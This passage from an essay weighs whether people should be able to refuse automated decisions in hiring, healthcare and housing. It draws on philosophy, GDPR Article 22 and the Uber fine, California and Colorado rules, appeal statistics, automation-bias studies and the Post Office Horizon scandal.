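Pettit's theory supports individual refusal less directly than this might suggest. He puts more weight on whether people can effectively contest power, and doesn't require them to consent to every use of it. A regulator that answered to the public, tested hiring software and could ban it might restrain the employer better than one applicant's opt-out. Opting out would also leave her to a recruiter who may have just as much unchecked discretion. So his argument counts heavily against assurance backed only by the system's owner, but much less against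 assurance enforced by an accountable public body.

### Patients who would rather have a doctor

Some arguments for refusal are about machines in particular. The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by artificial intelligence (AI). They point to the doctor's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them. A woman with cancer, for instance, may discover only by talking to her doctor that she would give up some months of life to avoid another round of treatment. Ploug and Holm also cite the bias and opacity of AI systems, and patients' rational concerns about how AI in healthcare will affect society. A patient might fear, for example, that doctors who rely on software will lose their skills.

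A good part of the case would hold even if a test of quality were perfect. Better software would resolve the worry about bias, and perhaps the one about opacity. It would do nothing for the patient who wants help working out what she values. It might strengthen the concern about society, because doctors will presumably rely more on software that rarely fails.

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to Ploug and Holm, accepts the right but rejects the defence based on rational concerns. If the right depended on whether a patient's concern was rational, someone would have to judge her ideology or religion. This objection is good, because a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion for reasons her doctors think mistaken, and a right to refuse AI would be worth much less if the hospital could judge her reasons.

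Ploug and Holm (2022) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* for a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a physician. Holm (2024) nevertheless suggests that patients may need a right to refuse AI involvement and receive "human only" care, as well as rights to know about the AI and contest its results.

Ploug is also the lead author of a commentary that calls for rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, he observes that patients differ in how they value accuracy, bias and the role of AI in their care. He wants regulation to "move beyond system-level safety and account for individual rights and participation". His argument is close to the warehouse applicant's complaint. A single standard for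 the whole system sets one balance between these values for everyone, including people who would have chosen a different one.

### What people need in order to act

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham base their argument on autonomy, which includes a person's ability to bring her values into the important parts of her life. They think using an algorithmic system is justifiable to the extent that the people subject to it can reasonably endorse it. That depends on the system's reliability, whether it holds people accountable for things they aren't responsible for, the stakes, and the relative burden it places on them. A quality test like California's mainly covers reliability.

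One of their cases concerns Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in July 2015 that left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move in with her when he left treatment. Her apartment complex had CoreLogic screen him with its CrimSAFE product, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The manager, who knew no more than Arroyo did, accepted the result and turned him down.

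Catherine Taylor, whose housing case Huq discusses, was a little better placed. She learned that a background check had wrongly attributed to her a drug charge against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois, so she at least knew what she had to disprove. By then she had lost out on a job at the Red Cross because of the mistake. She later found at least ten more companies supplying inaccurate reports about her, and several wouldn't correct their files.

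According to Rubel and colleagues, Taylor and the Arroyos suffered an informational wrong on top of the lost job and home. A person needs information to act effectively on her values (practical agency) and to control her beliefs and attitudes by weighing what supports them (cognitive agency). Suppose software rejects the warehouse applicant because she typed slowly. If nobody tells her why, she won't know to practise her typing, and she can't tell whether she should think less of her ability to pack boxes.

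This argument supports a right to information, not to a human decision, and Rubel and colleagues say other considerations can outweigh even that claim. But it counts against the idea that an employer with accurate software owes the applicant nothing more, because an accurate rejection can leave her as uninformed as a mistaken one.

### Whose decision is it?

A patient's right to refuse treatment seems natural because her body is her own. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. But the warehouse job is the employer's to give. An applicant can't insist that the employer interview her in the morning or ignore her references, so it isn't obvious why she should be able to insist that it ignore a score. If she dislikes the method, she can apply elsewhere, and the employer will have taken nothing from her. Simmons's comparison seems to support the employer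 too, because if a good company has no right to her business, she presumably has no right to its jobs.

The objection also applies within medicine. A patient's right to decline treatment doesn't entitle her to whatever treatment she would prefer. If she declines an AI diagnosis and goes home, she is only keeping others away from her body, but if she asks for a doctor's diagnosis instead, she is requesting a service that may take the doctor away from other patients. Her claim over her own body is therefore not enough to justify Holm's "human only" care.

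So medical consent doesn't transfer straightforwardly to hiring. A defender of refusal has to find some other claim that the applicant holds, and three are plausible.

The employer may control something she needs. People can't live the lives they choose without work, housing, education, credit and healthcare, so whoever controls access to these arguably owes them more than a shopkeeper owes someone who wants a discount. The law already limits an employer's choice of method on similar grounds. Discrimination law does so, and since 1988 US federal law has stopped most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. This reply covers hiring, renting, lending and college admission, but not a shop's loyalty scheme or the order in which a dating app shows profiles. It is strongest for public benefits, because a claimant may be legally entitled to the money. Its weakness is that it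 supports fair treatment in general, which an employer might provide with good software and a proper appeal.

The applicant may also have a claim over information about herself, even though she has none over the job. This reply is strongest when software collects or infers things she never chose to present, such as the emotion in her voice or a criminal record a screening company bought in bulk. It is weak for a multiple-choice test she filled in for the employer to mark. A recruiter could also read much of the same file, so the claim is often an objection to anyone using the data, more than to a machine using it. The exception is software that draws conclusions no recruiter could, for example from the length of her pauses.

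Finally, "apply elsewhere" is a fair answer only if there is somewhere else to apply. A benefits agency has no competitors. If most warehouses in a region buy the same screening product, the same misjudgement may keep her out of all of them. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat defends a qualified right partly because people need alternatives or leverage to keep working and deciding things for themselves. The South African retailer Pick n Pay scrapped a trial of self-checkout machines in 2016 after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. A lone applicant has no such leverage, so the law would have to give her the alternative. Of the three replies, this one most directly supports a human route, but it covers only monopolies and widely shared tools, and it doesn't apply if plenty of similar employers still use recruiters.

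All three claims can apply at once to a person who already earns a living through an online platform. The platform controls his income, judges him on data it has gathered about him, and may have few rivals.

### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Some of Uber's drivers in France were in roughly that position. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. After 171 drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranks the fine as the second largest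 so far under the GDPR.

The main violation was of Article 22, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the deactivations fell under the rule because no human took part in them. Neither the French nor the Dutch regulator's summary bases the violation on how often the software misjudged a driver, and a certificate of accuracy would not have changed the fact that nobody reviewed the decisions. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed them first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review.

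*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three exceptions to Article 22. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. None of the exceptions depends on how well the system works, which is the clearest difference from California's rule.

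But Article 22 isn't quite a right to refuse either. European regulators read it as a prohibition, so it protects a person even if she doesn't object. Under the consent exception, she can prevent the automated decision by saying no, but under the contract exception she has to ask for human intervention instead, which is much closer to an appeal. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of a significant effect. A European warehouse would therefore have to get the applicant's explicit consent, identify a law that allows the decision, or show that it needed the software to conclude a contract. Showing that need would be difficult if recruiters could do the job.

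In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. Its version of Article 22 turned the prohibition on solely automated decisions into a list of permitted cases, and let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. A first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to remove this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups.

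Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors declined to adopt an earlier version. EDRi assessed a draft from March, so its analysis doesn't show how the October mandate would affect Article 22. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's joint committee draft from June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February. Parliament and the Council can negotiate only after that. Until they agree and the new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as it stands.

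Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except when the decisions involve sensitive data.

### Rights to refuse outside Europe

South Korea and China give people a right closer to an opt-out. Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let a person refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects her rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human reconsider it, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The right doesn't apply if the decision rests on her consent, a legal requirement or the needs of a contract, though she can still ask for an explanation. These exceptions closely resemble those in Article 22.

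Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on her rights and interests, and refuse the decision if an organisation makes it solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify who or what must make the decision instead. An organisation can avoid the refusal right by giving a human a real part in the decision, as it can in California.

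The White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". This depended on people's reasonable expectations in the context, and on the need to keep services accessible and protect the public from especially harmful effects. The Blueprint listed safe and effective systems as a separate principle, so it did not treat a working system as a substitute for the opt-out. It never had legal force, and the administration that issued it left office in January 2025.

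## The case for public authorisation

In each of these countries, legislators or officials decided when a person could refuse an automated decision. Some philosophers think public bodies should decide this, because power over many people needs authorisation from those people acting together. An auditor can measure how many able applicants a hiring system rejects, but has no special standing to say how many is too many. One applicant can't settle that either, because if she opts out, the system will still score everyone else the same way.

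Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, develop this view for automated decisions. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. The warehouse has this power over its applicants, and so does the company that designed its software, because it decided which answers would score well. Each needs to be entitled to the power it has.

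They don't think every automated decision needs fresh authorisation. National law already lets employers choose their staff, and that may cover software that screens applicants. The problem arises when automation gives power to someone new, or changes the power someone already had. For example, American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. This gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, a program probably doesn't change anyone's power if it marks a multiple-choice test just as a recruiter would. But a product that scores how long applicants hesitate gives its seller a say in hiring, and lets the employer judge people on something recruiters never measured.

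### Accuracy, fairness and popularity

Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions about power from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who holds it. A defendant may ask why Magistrate Smith, rather than a passer-by called Joe, gets to decide her bail. Smith's accuracy doesn't answer her question, because Joe might decide accurately too. Accuracy, like fairness and efficiency, concerns how someone uses power.

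This is close to Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy, but Stone and Mittelstadt use it against other critics of automation. Those critics often call a system illegitimate because it makes mistakes or treats groups unfairly. But a company could then fix those problems and claim a right to decide.

Quality still matters in their account. It can justify the use of power by someone who has no right to it. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but there was good reason to let it enforce the law against murder. Authorisation can also come with conditions. If a legislature permits hiring software only if it works, an employer who uses software that doesn't work is acting without authority. California's quality test makes more sense if read this way, as a limit on a permission that has to come from the public.

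Popularity doesn't confer a right to decide either. Social scientists often call an institution legitimate if the public believes it is, but the public can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron were well regarded until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people rarely re-examine services they use every day, computers seem objective, and owners often keep secret how the systems work. They still think public opinion is worth studying, since a company that loses public support may have to change its behaviour.

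In May 2024 Consumer Reports surveyed a representative sample of 2,022 American adults about algorithms in important decisions. *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people were uncomfortable with every use the survey described, including banks assessing loans and landlords screening tenants. If an algorithm had decided whether they got a job interview, 83 per cent would want to know what information it had used, and 91 per cent would want a chance to correct mistakes. These answers show which safeguards people want, but not whether they would accept the system if it had those safeguards. Even if everyone accepted it, that wouldn't show that the employer was entitled to use it.

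### Consent, public reason and democracy

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three ways an automated system might become legitimate. One is consent, which they find inadequate for important decisions, partly because, as Solove argues, people can't judge what they are agreeing to. Consent also requires reasonable alternatives, and poor people usually have the fewest. If legitimacy depended on consent, poor people would face illegitimate systems most often. This objection largely doesn't apply to a right to opt out, because a legal right to a human decision would supply the missing alternative.

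The second possibility is public reason, an idea from John Rawls. He held that political power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens have to defend those essentials with reasons that others can share, such as equal basic liberties, rather than the doctrines of one religion. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has suggested that such reasons could also settle disputes about algorithms.

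Stone and Mittelstadt reply that shared reasons leave too much undecided. A court that uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend can set it to detain fewer harmless people, but will then release more people who go on to commit crimes. Citizens who agree about liberty and equality can still disagree about which setting to choose. The warehouse has a similar choice between turning away able applicants and hiring unsuitable ones. Public reason may work better for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, or in groups whose members share many beliefs, such as some professions.

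Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democracy, which can settle a question even when people disagree. People who live together will always constrain one another, so on this view power is objectionable because some people have more of it than others. Democratic procedures reduce this inequality by giving each person equal influence over the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt don't promise that the resulting systems will be fairer or more accurate.

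Public authorisation has practical difficulties. Millions of people can't vote on every scoring model, so they need representatives. To keep their influence roughly equal, people must be able to choose those representatives, know which policies they plan to carry out, and contest what those representatives do. Most voters also lack technical expertise, but this matters less than it seems. Legislatures and regulators authorise insurance companies and set rules on capital and discrimination, but leave the companies to calculate premiums. They could likewise set the rules for automated decisions and leave the engineering to experts. Rich people also have more political influence than poor people in every existing democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees.

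### California's voters and their agency

In 2020, California voters passed an initiative with an instruction for a new agency to write rules "governing access and opt-out rights" for automated decisions. That instruction included no exception for software that works.

When the agency proposed its rules, both supporters and opponents appealed to what the voters had decided. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) argues that the voters created rights against certain uses of data, such as its sale, but no separate right to opt out of automated decisions. In its view, the agency could only explain how those rights apply when a business uses automation. The state's legislature had considered several bills on automated systems that never became law, and the Chamber also thought it undemocratic for "five unelected board members" to introduce similar policies through regulation.

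ACLU California Action's *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025) takes the opposite view, pointing out that the initiative's stated purposes include letting people control how businesses use their information. The Greenlining Institute (2025), which campaigns for economic justice for communities of color, also cited the majority who voted for the initiative in 2020. The initiative gives both sides some support because it also calls for attention to the effects on business and innovation, as CalChamber notes.

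ACLU California Action wanted narrower exceptions. It asked the agency to remove the human appeal exception, because reviewers tend to trust the machine and might approve its decisions in bulk. It said that "necessary", then a condition in the draft, shouldn't just mean profitable, since universities had sorted thousands of applications for decades without such software. It also wanted an objective standard for "works as intended". Some emotion-recognition systems are claimed to be about 75 to 80 per cent accurate, and it was unclear from the draft whether that was enough.

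Consumer Reports had asked that businesses tell people how they would be assessed if they opted out, and the CPPA agreed to require this in its May 2025 revision. But the revision also dropped many of the checks on businesses. In *Comments of Consumer Reports*, Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) objected, citing software that had failed simple tests. Journalists found that a hiring product called Retorio changed its assessment of an applicant when the applicant put on glasses or a headscarf. Another product, Curious Thing, gave high marks for English to someone who answered only in German.

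The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records the agency's answers to comments on the revised text. One commenter complained that an employer could now just declare that it qualified for an exception, and the agency answered that a business "must actually comply". Another asked how a company would determine that its software works, and suggested requiring reasonable steps to verify it. The agency declined, again saying that its wording was flexible, and so passed up a chance to restore some duty to test.

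The agency again defended the hiring exception by citing same-day jobs. It refused to extend the exception to dismissals because a business is unlikely to dismiss so many people in one day that opt-outs become unworkable.

### Whether rulemaking can take away a right

If the Chamber is right about the statute, the warehouse applicant has lost nothing, because the California Privacy Protection Agency never had the authority to give her an opt-out. The agency thought the voters had ordered it to create one. When a commenter asked it to delete the opt-out, it replied that it could not amend the statute. It considered itself bound to provide the right but free to decide on exceptions.

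The agency read the exception as setting the limits of a new right, not as taking away one that people already had. Agencies routinely set such limits, and the insurance companies in Stone and Mittelstadt's example also depend partly on agency rules.

But the authorisation is weak by Stone and Mittelstadt's own conditions. Elected officials appoint the board, so voters have only indirect control over it. The initiative's instruction also did not tell voters that working software would cancel an opt-out. The public could object in comments from November 2024 to February 2025 and at two hearings. But the agency did not propose dropping the duty to evaluate until 9 May. It gave the public until 2 June to respond and then, according to the CPPA, made no further substantive changes.

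A comment period isn't a vote either, because an agency has to answer objections but doesn't have to do what most commenters want. A trade association is also much more likely to send a detailed legal submission than someone looking for warehouse work. The exception therefore has some democratic authority, but less than if the legislature had debated and passed it. If it had, the applicant would have a weaker case that her employer had no right to use the software, though she could still argue that the law was bad.

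### Authorisation by a union

Collective bargaining is a smaller-scale form of authorisation. A union can negotiate which data a scheduling program uses, how the employer tests it and who corrects its mistakes. In the United States, once most workers in a group choose a union, it bargains for all of them, including those who voted against it. Workers can therefore be bound by an agreement without individually consenting to it, but the people making the decision know the work and can renegotiate when the agreement expires.

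Unions are better placed to help with the part of California's exception that covers the allocation of work and pay than with the part that covers hiring, because applicants don't yet belong to the group a union bargains for. In 1989 the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees bargaining in most of the private sector, held that employers had to negotiate over drug tests for current employees but not over tests for applicants. Germany goes further by requiring works councils, which employees elect, to agree to an employer's guidelines for selecting new staff, but applicants can't vote for the council.

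American labour law also lets unions bargain away some of their members' rights but not others. A union can give up the right to strike for the length of a contract, but the Supreme Court explained in 1974 that it can't give up a member's right to be free from employment discrimination. A right to refuse scheduling software seems closer to the right to strike, because it mostly concerns working conditions that colleagues share. Refusing analysis of one's face seems more like the right to be free from discrimination, because it protects something personal that colleagues have no obvious claim to bargain away.

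### Majorities and the people they outvote

The main objection to collective authorisation is that a majority may trade away protections that only a minority needs. In the 1940s, for example, a railway union that excluded Black workers used its position as their bargaining representative to push Black firemen out of their jobs. Hiring software could divide people less openly. If a program analysed applicants' voices, most voters might benefit from faster hiring while a few people with speech impairments bore most of the errors, and having an equal vote wouldn't help those people much.

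The usual reply is that rights and courts can limit what majorities do. In the railway case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that the union had to represent all the workers fairly. ACLU California Action points to the right to privacy in California's constitution, which applies to private companies as well as the government. Voters approved that right in 1972, so this limit on majorities also has democratic support.

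Such limits give only partial protection. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 1994 that the privacy right applied to private organisations, but in the same case it allowed a sports association to drug-test college athletes. Voters can also amend the state constitution by a simple majority, as they did in 2008 to end same-sex marriage. A federal court struck the amendment down, but same-sex couples couldn't marry there again until 2013.

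Courts can also check whether an agency has followed its instructions. CalChamber cites a rule that courts must strike down regulations that "enlarge or impair" a statute's scope. It used the rule to attack the opt-out, but an applicant could use it to attack the exception, arguing that the exception impairs a right the voters ordered.

These protections work best for people who belong to a recognisable group. Suppose the software rejects an able applicant because she phrases her answers in an unusual way. She may have no discrimination claim, and too few people share her problem to form a voting bloc. A public decision to allow the software does little for her unless it also gives her a way to correct a mistake in her own case.

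## The case for quality tests combined with appeal and compensation

The rejected applicant could get that remedy through a right to challenge the result, without regaining the right to refuse. On this conditional view, an organisation with a working system may withhold the opt-out only if people can contest its decisions, correct the data behind them and receive compensation for errors. California's human appeal exception partly follows this approach by allowing a review in place of an opt-out. American credit reporting is an older example, since people can dispute what is in their files but can't refuse to be scored.

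### Complaints that accuracy doesn't answer

An employer could reasonably claim that the warehouse's software works, but each of the 40 able applicants it rejected would still have a good complaint. An appeal lets them make it. One applicant can tell a reviewer that she packed boxes for six years at another warehouse, which no test of the software's overall record would reveal.

Correction deals with mistakes in the data, such as the drug charge that wrongly appeared in Catherine Taylor's background check. Software can process such a record correctly and still reach the wrong result. If the employer reverses its decision but nobody corrects the record, the next employer will probably make the same mistake.

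Compensation is for losses that reversing a decision can't undo. If the warehouse accepts the applicant's appeal after six weeks, the vacancies may be gone, and even if it hires her, she has lost six weeks' pay. Compensation also gives the employer a reason to prevent mistakes. Without it, an employer with ten applicants for every job loses very little by rejecting a good one.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the choice between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody can take something you own unless you agree to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without your agreement but must pay a price that a court or other public body sets. A government that needs land for a road usually relies on a liability rule, because otherwise one stubborn owner could block the road. A right to refuse automated decisions works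 like a property rule, and the conditional view moves it towards a liability rule. The argument is strongest where individual refusals would be very burdensome, as in the CPPA's example of same-day hiring.

Nozick also required compensation. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a protective agency may forbid people to enforce their rights by risky methods, but must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage. One could argue from his principle that an employer owes applicants compensation for taking away their opt-out.

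But people would receive less compensation under the conditional view than under a true liability rule. The landowner is paid because the government took the land, whether or not the road was a good idea, while the applicant is paid only if the software was wrong about her. If it correctly rejected her, she gets nothing for having to submit to it. Simmons would presumably say that her main complaint remains, since a company doesn't gain a right to unwilling customers by offering refunds. Nor would compensation help Ploug and Holm's patient, who wants to talk to a doctor to work out what she values.

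### Refusing beforehand and appealing afterwards

Someone who refuses has to do so before she knows what the software would have decided, so she may give up a favourable result. Someone with a right of appeal can wait for the decision and ask a person to reconsider it if the software rejects her. An applicant who mainly wants the job might sensibly prefer a good appeal to an opt-out. The employer may also prefer appeals, because it has to review only the disputed cases.

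But she has to do much more to appeal than to refuse. She can refuse without giving a reason, but to win an appeal she usually has to persuade someone that the decision was wrong, and the employer holds most of the evidence she needs. A law can help by requiring the employer to disclose that evidence, or by making the employer prove that its decision was right.

Opting out and appealing also put the burden of delay on different people. If she opts out, the employer has to find a recruiter and perhaps leave a vacancy open for longer, whereas if she appeals, the rejection normally stands while she waits. But a decision doesn't have to take effect before the person is heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to give people on welfare a hearing before cutting off their payments, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting for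 one. An employer could similarly hold a few vacancies open until it had decided the appeals, although that would be hard in same-day hiring.

### What people can demand in Britain, Colorado and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closest to the conditional view. When an organisation makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement, it must give her information about it and let her give her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. She generally can't insist on these things before the decision is made.

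A British applicant can also ask the employer to correct inaccurate data about her, and should normally get an answer within a month. If a breach of data protection law causes her financial loss or distress, she can sue for compensation. But she has to show a breach, and a misjudgement by well-run software might not be one. Under the conditional view, she would get compensation for the misjudgement even without a breach.

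Colorado's law, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, has a wider scope than California's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. A recruiter who reads the score and makes up her own mind could therefore still be using covered software, whereas in California her involvement would take the decision outside the rules.

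A Colorado business must give notice before it uses the software. If the result is unfavourable, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the data it used. She can have factual mistakes corrected, such as the wrong home town, but the business doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. To challenge a rating of "unreliable", she would have to ask for human review.

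The statute defines that review quite strictly. The reviewer must have training and authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. But the business owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A warehouse that rejected 900 people could argue that reviewing them all would be unreasonable, and the applicant can't know beforehand whether that argument would succeed. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt rules clarifying the requirement.

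She can't sue under the new law if the employer ignores her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 that office must usually give a business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. The law creates no new right to compensation, although people can still sue for discrimination, and a business can't defend itself by showing it complied with the new rules.

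California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, protects people who already have a job. An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on software, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies mainly on software for such a decision must have a person corroborate the result, for example from personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

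When the employer tells the worker of its decision, it must also tell her in writing that it relied mainly on software, and give her the contact details of someone who can tell her more. She can then request a description of the data about her that the software used. But SB 947 gives her no right to correct the data or appeal the decision. An April 2025 draft of its forerunner, SB 7, included both rights. According to Legiplex, which tracks legislation, the draft gave workers 30 days to appeal and required employers to reply within 14 business days and, if the reviewer agreed with the worker, to correct the decision within 21. Both houses passed a version of SB 7, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

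SB 947 is stronger on the burden of proof. Once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer has the records. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, while a worker who earned $700 a week and took eight weeks to find a similar job would lose $5,600. Courts can also award punitive damages, but the law sets no payment for a worker who loses her job because of a mistake.

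A union can waive SB 947 for the workers it represents if their contract explicitly says so and protects them from "algorithmic management". A non-union worker can't be asked to give up the law's protections this way, but she also has nobody to negotiate better ones for her.

### How often people appeal

All these rights work only if somebody uses them. Some of the best figures on this come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

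In 2024 the insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials and succeeded at least partly in 80.7 per cent of those appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that the share of denials appealed was up from 7.5 per cent in 2019 but almost unchanged from 2023.

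These figures cover every denial, whether a person or a program made it, so they don't measure how often algorithms go wrong. They also don't show that four-fifths of all denials were mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document.

Still, appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. If only one in ten of those unchallenged denials was wrong, the system left almost as many mistakes in place as it corrected. A defender of the conditional view can fairly cite the 380,000 reversals, since a quality test alone would not have helped those patients. But a right of appeal can work very well for the people who use it and still leave a large share of the errors uncorrected.

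If the 40 able applicants whom the warehouse rejected appealed and won at the same rates, about four would have their rejections overturned. The real number could well be lower, because a patient often has a doctor who knows the rules and wants the treatment approved, while a job applicant usually has nobody to help and may find it easier to apply elsewhere. An employer could raise the number by reviewing a random sample of rejections without waiting for appeals.

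### Whether reviewers correct the machine

An appeal also does little good if the reviewer simply agrees with the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the software when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often make the result worse. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes a bad system look safe and lets its owners blame the clerk who failed to catch the mistake. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

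Later experiments give him a good deal of support. In a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were just as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

In the same year Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people screened job candidates. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Human review therefore failed to remove the software's bias.

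Some evidence supports the other side. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a program that estimated the risk to each child, and for a time a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong. The staff were experienced, had other information about the family, and were free to disagree. Participants in an online experiment usually lack at least one of these advantages.

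Unlike people in most of these studies, a reviewer hearing an appeal knows that somebody objects and often has new evidence to consider, which probably helps the person appealing. This may partly explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse so many denials on appeal. The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people relied less on mistaken advice when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before seeing the software's advice. They also liked these designs less. An employer could apply this by giving its reviewer the application and the applicant's objections, and withholding the score until the reviewer had reached a view.

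Colorado's rule that reviewers must not default to the software targets the right problem, but it may not change how reviewers behave. It would be more informative to know how often a company's reviewers overturn decisions, and how often they catch known errors planted among their cases as a test. None of the three laws expressly requires a company to publish either figure.

### The Post Office and its computers

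The most serious danger is that a person may have a right to contest a computer's output but no practical way to show that it is wrong. This happened to sub-postmasters, who ran local branches for Britain's Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office moved their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters cover these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

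Until April 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but it didn't have to prove that Horizon worked until the defence produced some evidence that it hadn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have supplied such evidence.

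Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked several times for more of those records before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal didn't quash her conviction until 2021.

In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The 555 sub-postmasters who brought the case had just settled it for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that. They received further compensation only through later government schemes. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

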